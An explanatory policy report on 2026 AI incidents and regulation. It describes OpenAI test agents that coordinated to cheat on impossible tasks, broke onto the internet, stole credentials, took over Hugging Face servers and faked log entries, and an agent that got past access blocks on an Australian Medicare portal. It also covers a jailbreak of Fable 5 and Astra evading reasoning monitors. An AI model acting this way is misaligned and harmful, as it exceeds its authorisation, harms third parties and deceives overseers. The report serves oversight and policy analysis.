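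Two models did the damage. One was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents, and that only a few of its staff used. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers.

The main independent account of the attack is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI on METR's behalf and reconstructed the attack from about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. That was too much for them to read in six days, so they left most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They saw no sign that its analysis was deliberately misleading, but could not rule this out.

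Many of the tasks were impossible because the weakness could not be used as the task required. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

### What the agents did

Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some found they could leave messages for each other on an internal server, and between 8 and 13 July about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. They divided up the work, with one agent handing out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments because the results might help the group, even though this would probably make them fail their own tasks.

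The agents also found a way onto the internet, where they collected login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of the company's dataset servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to controlling several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. About 700 agents took part.

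OpenAI at first thought the agents were after the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they expected the program to check how they had obtained the flags. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

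The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but they joined in anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security signals, detected the intrusion. Staff then needed help analyzing a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first tried commercial AI models, but the deployment-stage safeguards on those models blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. The attacking agents were running without such safeguards. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

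When Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, it did not know whose model was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that had broken into the company's own research systems. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI discovered that it was responsible.

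### How long OpenAI had, and how long it took

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the start of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | −46 |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue | −14 |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken control of an internal server | −6 |
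| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | −4 |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins | 0 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents off | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 19 July | OpenAI begins stopping the tests | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents | 9 |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the internal model | 14 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a pause in training | 38 |

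OpenAI recognised the attack as its own nine days after it began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly. The attack had been over for a week by then, so if the attack itself had been the first warning, OpenAI would have been far too late to prevent it.

But earlier warnings left 46, 14 or 6 days to respond, depending on which warning one counts as usable. OpenAI could have stopped its tests at any point. It did act quickly on 5 July, taking the server offline that day and repairing the weakness it had found. Two days later it restarted the tests, and by 8 July agents had reached the internet by another route. The managers in charge of security incidents had not understood what the message board was or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes the company's findings as showing that OpenAI missed or did not act on several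 warnings.

Most of the response lag therefore came from recognising the problem and deciding what to do about it. Stopping the tests was quick. On 19 July OpenAI began shutting them down about five and a half hours after the alert. A similar reaction on 27 June would have ended the run two weeks before the attack, but it would have prevented the attack only if OpenAI had also kept the tests off until the isolation worked. Signs of hacking were easy to dismiss at the time because staff were watching a test in which agents were supposed to hack things.

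OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and they are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, staff would have had over 24 hours to respond and needed about one. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this claim, because the investigators' work did not cover how effective its safeguards are. In June staff needed a reason to stop a test. Pausing is now the default after an alarm, and that change is probably more important than the extra speed.

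The monitoring also depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agent records they examined contained faked entries, all of them small experiments. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless they concern different records.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent was looking up figures on health spending in Australia. A website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, blocked some of its requests. The agent got around the block, opened files that were not public and, according to the authorities, wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI says the agent saw only aggregate statistics and internal file names. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare,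 Albanese reveals* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no sign so far that the agent had accessed personal information.

OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports the company's explanation that the agent was part of an internal evaluation, and that OpenAI learned what it had done only in August, during a review prompted partly by the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI therefore took between 44 and 74 days to notice the access, and then between 10 and 40 days to tell the government. A legal deadline for reporting incidents would shorten only the time between noticing an incident and reporting it.

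The government was not especially fast either. The agency that runs the portal took five days to tell the country's cybersecurity centre, and Albanese made the news public on 24 September, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports on emails and texts that show further government delays.

All of this came too late to prevent the access, because the agent did everything on 18 June, when nobody was watching. To prevent it, a rule would have had to apply to the test itself, for example by requiring the developer to monitor any agent it gives access to other people's websites.

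### Which models had already been released

The timing argument depends on cases in which an unreleased model did the harm, because only those cases show that a rule starting at release would have come too late. When a released model does harm in a test, such a rule would already have applied, and the test conditions are at fault.

| Harm | Model | Released? | What a release rule could have done |
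|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, about 95% of the agents | Internal research model | No, and OpenAI had no plans to | Nothing, because it would never have applied |
| Hugging Face attack, about 5% of the agents | GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards | Yes, probably before the attack | Set conditions for the product, but not for the test |
| Break-in at OpenAI itself, 19 July | At least one other internal model | No, and OpenAI had no plans to | Nothing |
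| Medicare portal, 18 June | A "research model" | Probably not | Nothing, if the model was unreleased |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the internal model was the main driver of the incident. That model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a licensing scheme based on training compute would have treated the two alike, even though the internal model was far more heavily involved. OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents for these experiments, so scale-out, which normally follows release, happened during testing.

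GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller part, but one of its agents repeated the break-in on another Hugging Face server. Wijk and colleagues describe the model as publicly deployed. In its 21 July statement, OpenAI (2026) contrasts it with a "pre-release model", which suggests that it was on sale at the time of the attack. Customers, however, get a version with safeguards. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the standard instructions and software it provides to programming customers could cut the model's tendency to break into forbidden systems to under 1% of its level in the test set-up. If that figure is right, the controls on the released product were working and OpenAI had left them out of the test.

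EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) calls the system in the Medicare case a research model, which suggests, but does not prove, that customers could not use it. The case is therefore weaker evidence for the timing argument than the attack on Hugging Face, but it shows just as clearly how slowly news of a testing accident can travel.

The problem is not limited to OpenAI. Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed incidents in 2026 that arose in evaluations, and Wijk and colleagues mention improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. Each of these incidents counts towards the case against release rules only if the model involved was unreleased at the time.

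These cases are also a problem for people who want regulators to require more testing before release. To measure the worst a model can do, testers have to switch off its safeguards and let it try. A licensing law like the one in *Certified Safe* would need rules on isolation and monitoring during the experiments it requires, or it could cause some of the harm it was meant to prevent.

### Repairable harm and graver harm

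Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact of the Medicare access "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. People who think controls at deployment are enough can reply that there was more time to respond than the timing argument assumes. If a victim can undo the damage, intervention still helps after an attack has begun, and even the work OpenAI did on 20 July was useful.

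This is true of credentials and computers but less true of private data. The agents moved some of that data through public pages, and deleting a page does not remove any copies that others may have made.

Hugging Face, the victim, also contributed more to the repair than the developer did. The agents were in its systems for about two and a half days, and it detected and removed them without knowing where they came from. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to invest in resilience. But Hugging Face is a technology company with AI-assisted monitoring. The Australian government, which had an ageing website, apparently learned of its break-in from OpenAI twelve weeks later. A hospital or a water company might be no better prepared than the government was.

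The damage was also limited because the agents were trying to raise a test score. OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers. Agents with the same access and a destructive aim could have deleted the data instead of reading it. If they had copied a model's weights to computers elsewhere, replacing passwords would not have brought the weights back. The time to prevent irreversible harm ends when the harm occurs, so a response nine days later would have been too late, and only the warnings of May, June and early July could have helped.

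The attack does not show that these agents would have done anything worse. A model that will break into a company for a test score might still refuse to hurt people, and the investigators did not examine whether it would. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she personally considers the attack "a major warning shot" and thinks it may be the last. There may well be others, but a warning helps only if someone notices it. The Medicare access was also a warning, and OpenAI did not notice it until after the attack on Hugging Face.

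## Holding back finished models such as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did their damage during a test, before any decision about release. But twice in 2026, a developer announced that it had a model with dangerous hacking skills and limited who could use it. These two cases are the best evidence for the view that deployment-stage controls can work, because nobody else can run many copies of a model that its owner keeps to itself.

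### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model's programming skill made it very good at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that attackers can use) and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of those flaws). According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that it trusted to stop customers from using these skills in attacks.

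Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could look for and fix flaws in their own systems. It offered up to $100 million of free use. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations on 2 June.

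The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on the model. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to take over, about 20 hours' work for a person. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. That many tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 at the prices Anthropic set for partners once their free use ran out, so the high inference costs Ord describes would hardly deter someone attacking a large company.

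The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones, since nobody was defending it and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against good defences. The model had failed to capture a second simulated network. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by mid-May a newer version had captured the second network in 3 of 10 attempts and the first in 6 of 10.

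In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. AISI's comparison is some evidence against his view, but it measured attacks on networks, not searches through code for flaws.

### Fable 5 and its 18-day suspension

Anthropic meant to sell models of this class once it had better safeguards. On 22 May it still said that no company, including Anthropic, had strong enough safeguards. It put Claude Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June, 18 days after that statement and 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, with strong safeguards added. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners.

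Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request and block those that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to also block many harmless requests, so that someone who fooled them slightly would still get nothing dangerous. The company says it doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before launch, and that outside testers found no method that defeated them broadly. Even so, 18 days is a short time to go from inadequate safeguards to adequate ones, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much the safeguards improved and how much Anthropic's standard changed.

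Anthropic had to switch the model off three days after the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order that arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an American official confirmed that the Commerce Department issued the order under its export control powers.

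The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could use one of them. Anthropic objects in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models already on sale could do the same. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks ordinary programming requests more often. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments. Customers got the model back the next day.

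This is a strong counterexample to the idea that governments need months or years to respond. The Commerce Department already had the powers it used, and it acted within three days of the launch. Whether it was right to act is less clear. Its letter gave no details of the danger, and most of the public account comes from Anthropic, which was losing sales. If Anthropic's tests are accurate, the government withdrew a product with hundreds of millions of users over something those users could have done with older models.

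### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" level for hacking ability. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

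On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. In one test, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a single file. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, 27 days after its first warning. In OpenAI's tests, Astra by then refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on separate classifiers and monitoring to catch the rest.

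OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations, and ordinary subscribers were to get it within days. Fortune (2026) reports that their version refuses "advanced cybersecurity tasks". OpenAI kept those functions for a small group of testers and planned to offer them next through Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that, under the programme's earlier offerings, Daybreak Blue members could use GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual cyber filters, while Daybreak Red offered a specialised model for more advanced work, such as checking that an exploit works.

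Both companies thus came to sell their models to everyone but let only vetted customers use the models' hacking skills. The public then depends on the safeguards, because ordinary customers are already using the dangerous model. This happened quickly at Anthropic. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the restricted Mythos 5.1 scores 61.7% on a test of simulated cyberattacks, while Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, scores 67.6% when Anthropic removes its safeguards.

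On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Vetting customers would have done little to reduce this danger, because a model can exceed its instructions even when its user is honest. OpenAI made the decision itself, and by the end of November it had released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

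### Why a developer can recall one model and not another

Customers used Fable 5 through servers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners and never had a copy of the model. Anthropic could therefore cut everyone off at once, or add the new classifier without asking customers to install anything. It keeps their data for 30 days so that it can look for attacks it missed and close the accounts used for them.

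None of these controls work once a developer has published the weights. The classifiers are separate programs, and anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave them out. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, Anthropic could have taken down its own download page in response to the order of 12 June, but the copies people had already downloaded would have kept working.

### The adaptation buffer

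Even a developer that never publishes its weights can only delay the spread of a capability, because others will build similar models. In 2025 Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, introduced the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first model with a given capability and that capability becoming widely available. She argued that governments should use this time to prepare, since trying to stop the spread permanently would require ever more intrusive controls. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a 2024 paper by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, similarly recommends that societies learn to avoid, defend against and repair the harms of AI systems whose spread they cannot prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour resilience, but Toner's concept adds a limit on the time available to build it.

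For hacking, the buffer ends when attackers can get a model's skills without its safeguards. Fable 5's launch did not end it, provided its classifiers work, but an open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview would. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, and in July AISI put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. On those estimates, a comparable open-weight model would have been due between early August and early November 2026, counting from 7 April.

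These estimates are for typical models, and Mythos Preview may not have been one. In February AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos Preview was well ahead of that trend, though AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend. If it was a single jump, developers of open-weight models may need longer than usual to catch up.

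The buffer is the time available to respond to harms that require a capability to spread. A developer cannot lengthen it much by restricting its own model, because when it ends depends mainly on what other developers do. However, the restriction determines who has the capability in the meantime. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview entirely secret, the buffer would have been just as long, but its partners would not have fixed anything during it. There would have been no buffer if Anthropic had published the weights in April.

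### What defenders fixed

Four months is enough to deal with a single flaw, which takes about two months. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that programmers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. By convention, security researchers then wait about 45 more days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix.

The problem is the number of flaws. By 22 May Anthropic and its first partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones, though Anthropic did not say how many they had fixed. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Better figures exist for open-source software, whose code anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. The May figures in the table come from the dashboard quoted in *Anthropic's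 coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from the version that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November.

| Open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

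Between these dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw. The figures cover all Claude models and include minor flaws, some false alarms and probably some flaws that were fixed without Anthropic noticing, so the dangerous part of the backlog is smaller. However, a fix protects only the users who install it.

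The pace of fixes may be improving. VulnCheck, a security company, counted only 202 fixed flaws five months into the project, which implies more than 400 further fixes by early November if the two counts are comparable. But many possible flaws had not yet been reported to the maintainers. Claude models had found almost 38,000 by then, and outside security firms had had time to check about 6,400. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

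Companies that fix their own code have done better. Anthropic's business customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after it launched a security tool for them, which used a model already on general sale. The buffer therefore protects a company with paid programmers much better than it protects the volunteer projects whose code the company depends on. Paying more people to check reports and write fixes would probably help those projects more than an extra month of restricted access.

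When Anthropic published its May figures, almost none of the flaws had been fixed. Schneier found this odd and criticised the company for withholding the details. Anthropic has since published records of some of the flaws, and outsiders can check these records. Anthropic's explanation is that finding flaws has become much easier than fixing them, which also fits the later figures.

### What restricted access leaves uncovered

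Anthropic and OpenAI chose to hold these models back and decided for how long. Another developer with a similar model could have sold it without safeguards or published the weights. Compulsory approval before release would take that choice away from developers, but in June the American government had to rely on an export rule that was not designed for the purpose. The rule was meant to keep the models from foreigners, so if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American could still have misused them.

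Restrictions also fail if somebody steals the weights, because the thief can then do anything that a person who has downloaded an open-weight model can. OpenAI encrypts saved versions of Astra partly for this reason. Unauthorised use of a hosted model is less serious. According to the personal blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), members of a Discord group reached Mythos Preview by guessing its web address and using a contractor's access. Anthropic could block such intruders once it noticed them, because the weights would still be on servers it controlled.

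Limits on customers do not cover what a developer does with its own model. OpenAI accepts in *Path to Astra* that a model could attack outside systems on its own initiative during development as well as after release. It therefore applies two controls during development. Astra and similar models must pass an alignment test before staff use them, and monitors read their written reasoning. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to try.

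Keeping a model from customers does not slow its use in building the next one, and may speed that work up by leaving more chips free for research.

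## Which stage the law reaches in the European Union and the United States

A law that applies only after release does not cover a company's internal use of an unreleased model, so legislators sometimes tie duties to other events. A duty can begin when a company plans a large training run, when its staff start using the model widely, or after the model has caused harm. The European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) each use several of these triggers. The US Congress has passed no comparable law, but its members have proposed several since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026.

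### The EU AI Act before release

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and based it largely on its product safety laws, so most duties begin when a company puts a product on the market. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before that point, as well as models built and used only for scientific research. The development exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so if the test that reached Australia's Medicare portal had taken place in the EU, it might not have been exempt. But the Act's detailed rules on real-world testing are for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose staff.

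"Placing on the market" means making a model available in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether or not the company charges for it. Selling access through a server and publishing the weights both count, wherever the company trained the model.

The Act's duty to notify the European Commission about a model can begin before training does. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the reporting threshold in the revoked American order. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the Act's threshold or learning that the model will pass it. Companies reserve computing for a large run well in advance, so they usually know before they start. The developer does not need permission to train and can start at any time. It can also argue that a model above the threshold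 poses no systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, which partly deals with efficient models like DeepSeek-R1.

Developers of systemic-risk models have to test them, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Signing is voluntary but gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* points out that American companies have signed, though Meta refused in 2025.

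Signatories to the Code adopt a written safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission. During development they run light tests at preset milestones, such as a certain amount of training compute or a decision to give more people access. Before release they complete a full assessment and send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Code therefore requires some work during development, but companies choose the milestones themselves and can release a model without waiting for the AI Office to approve the report.

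### Whether the Act covers internal use

The Act is less clear about a company that notifies the Commission, trains the model and never sells it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, adds that the duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and if that use does not affect people's rights.

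The same recital also supports the opposite conclusion, since it implies that the duties apply when either condition fails. The Commission took this view in its July 2025 guidelines, which treat such internal use as a form of placing on the market. Whether automated AI research is "essential" to a product is still debatable. A company whose model leads a quarter of its research could hardly call the model incidental to its business. But it could reply that the next model is not yet a product, and that the Act exempts research on future products.

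OpenAI never meant to sell the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack, so on the narrow reading the Act would not have applied to it. On the broad reading the Act would have applied, because the model affected the rights of the people whose credentials it took. But nobody would have known about that effect until the attack had happened, when a duty to test the model first would have come too late.

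### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

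These powers are strong against a model offered as a product in Europe, but they would be much harder to use against an American laboratory that ran a model on its own servers and offered it to nobody there.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025), a legislative committee's analysis, SB 1047 would have required risk assessments and safeguards before release, with outside audits. It would also have banned the release or use of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. SB 53 contains no such ban. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes it as a law about published safety plans, incident reports and protection for employees who report dangers.

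Since 1 January 2026, the law has applied to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started a training run intended to exceed that level. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have the most extensive duties. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and protect unreleased weights. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.

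SB 53 is much clearer than the EU Act about internal use. The framework has to explain how the company reviews risks before using a model extensively itself, and how it deals with models that evade oversight. Large developers also send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Anthropic finished three models between July and October 2026, so a quarterly summary could arrive after the model it described had helped train a successor.

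SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Stolen weights or loss of control count as an incident only if somebody dies or is physically injured, and other harm counts only if it amounts to a catastrophe. A model deceiving its own developer to escape monitoring also counts if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and materially raises catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and targeted another company, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report it, unless the faked log entries counted as that kind of deception.

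The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company of this size, so the law relies more on publicity and on the evidence it gives officials. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November review for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends this approach. Companies know the most about their models, so the state lets them design their own safeguards and then checks their claims. The state can use what it learns to write better rules later, which is one answer to the evidence dilemma.

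Ziosi and colleagues nevertheless say that California still needs better evaluators, fuller information on serious incidents and a response to AI systems that fully automate AI research. Contributors to the review have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, but acting on these criticisms would require more from companies. The criticisms also expose a weakness in the approach, because a state that gathers evidence for a future law needs enough time to pass that law before the danger arrives.

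Newsom seems to have reached a similar conclusion. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that on 23 November Newsom asked lawmakers for outside oversight of large developers. He also wants the power to order an emergency shutdown when a system poses an imminent danger and its developer cannot or will not contain it. The request came almost 14 months after he signed SB 53.

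New York and Illinois have passed laws modelled on California's.

| Law | What triggers the duties | Comparison with SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Training a model above 10^26 operations, for companies with over $500 million in revenue; release; incidents | Takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, not 15 days. |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Development of a frontier model by a large company | A similar framework, which Ziosi and colleagues trace to SB 53. |

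CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes these state laws as part of an emerging consensus that companies should be required to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Licensing, which OpenAI advocated a few years ago, had dropped out of that consensus but has now come up again in Congress.

### One model under both laws

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue has signed the EU Code and plans to sell a new model in Europe and California. Training will take 2 × 10^26 operations over 100 days, or 2 × 10^24 a day. This will be the company's first model of this size.

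| Date in 2027 | Event | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Company settles the plan for the run | Notice due by 18 January | No duty yet |
| 1 February | Training starts | Safety framework due by 15 February | Duty to publish and follow a framework begins |
| 5 February | Run passes 10^25 operations | No new duty, because the company has given notice | No new duty |
| 22 March | Run passes 10^26 operations | Light tests at the company's own milestones | No new duty, because the intended total already counted |
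| 24 May | Staff start using the model extensively | Disputed | Review under the framework must come first; summary to the state by about 24 August |
| 1 September | Release | Full assessment and report due; Commission can restrict or withdraw the model | Public report due |

The Commission learns of the model 226 days before release, but the notice contains little beyond the size of the run. The Commission also cannot use its power to withdraw a model until the company has put the model on the market. California learns less than the Commission does at the start and more during internal use. The company does not have to wait for official approval on any of these dates.

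Both laws are weakest in the hundred days between 24 May and 1 September. If the company's agents broke into another firm's servers during a test in June, the company might not have to report it to either authority. If the same attack happened in September, after release, the Code would give the company five days to report it as a serious cyberattack involving the model.

### What Washington now does before a release

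No US federal statute requires companies to get approval for a new model, but the leading companies let the government test their models before release. The blog post *Washington just became AI's pre-deployment regulator* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, signed testing agreements in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements.

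The White House had shown little interest in such checks until Mythos Preview was announced, according to Bullock (2026) in *Congress Should Do Something*. President Trump signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity around the beginning of June, and by late July officials were close to finishing a voluntary system for reviewing models before release. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, reports that it was still unclear how the reviews would work, which models they would cover and whether companies could really refuse.

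*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes approval before release as the administration's current approach. That is a fair description of the practice, but a company that refused the review would break no statute. Refusing still seems risky, because officials might use their export powers against the company, as they did against Anthropic in June with the order that took Fable 5 off the market.

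Informal approval can be faster than a statute, but it is less predictable. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities to Fable 5 but received very different treatment. The paper suggests that the outcome may depend on a company's relationship with the White House, and it calls for Congress to make vetting mandatory. A statute would also require officials to state what they were testing for.

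In September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced deadlines in a statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The companies are to hire auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also promised a timetable for technical controls to keep models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. Such technical controls could have helped against the Hugging Face attack, because they would apply inside the laboratory. But a company that missed the deadlines would face no legal penalty.

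### The proposals before Congress

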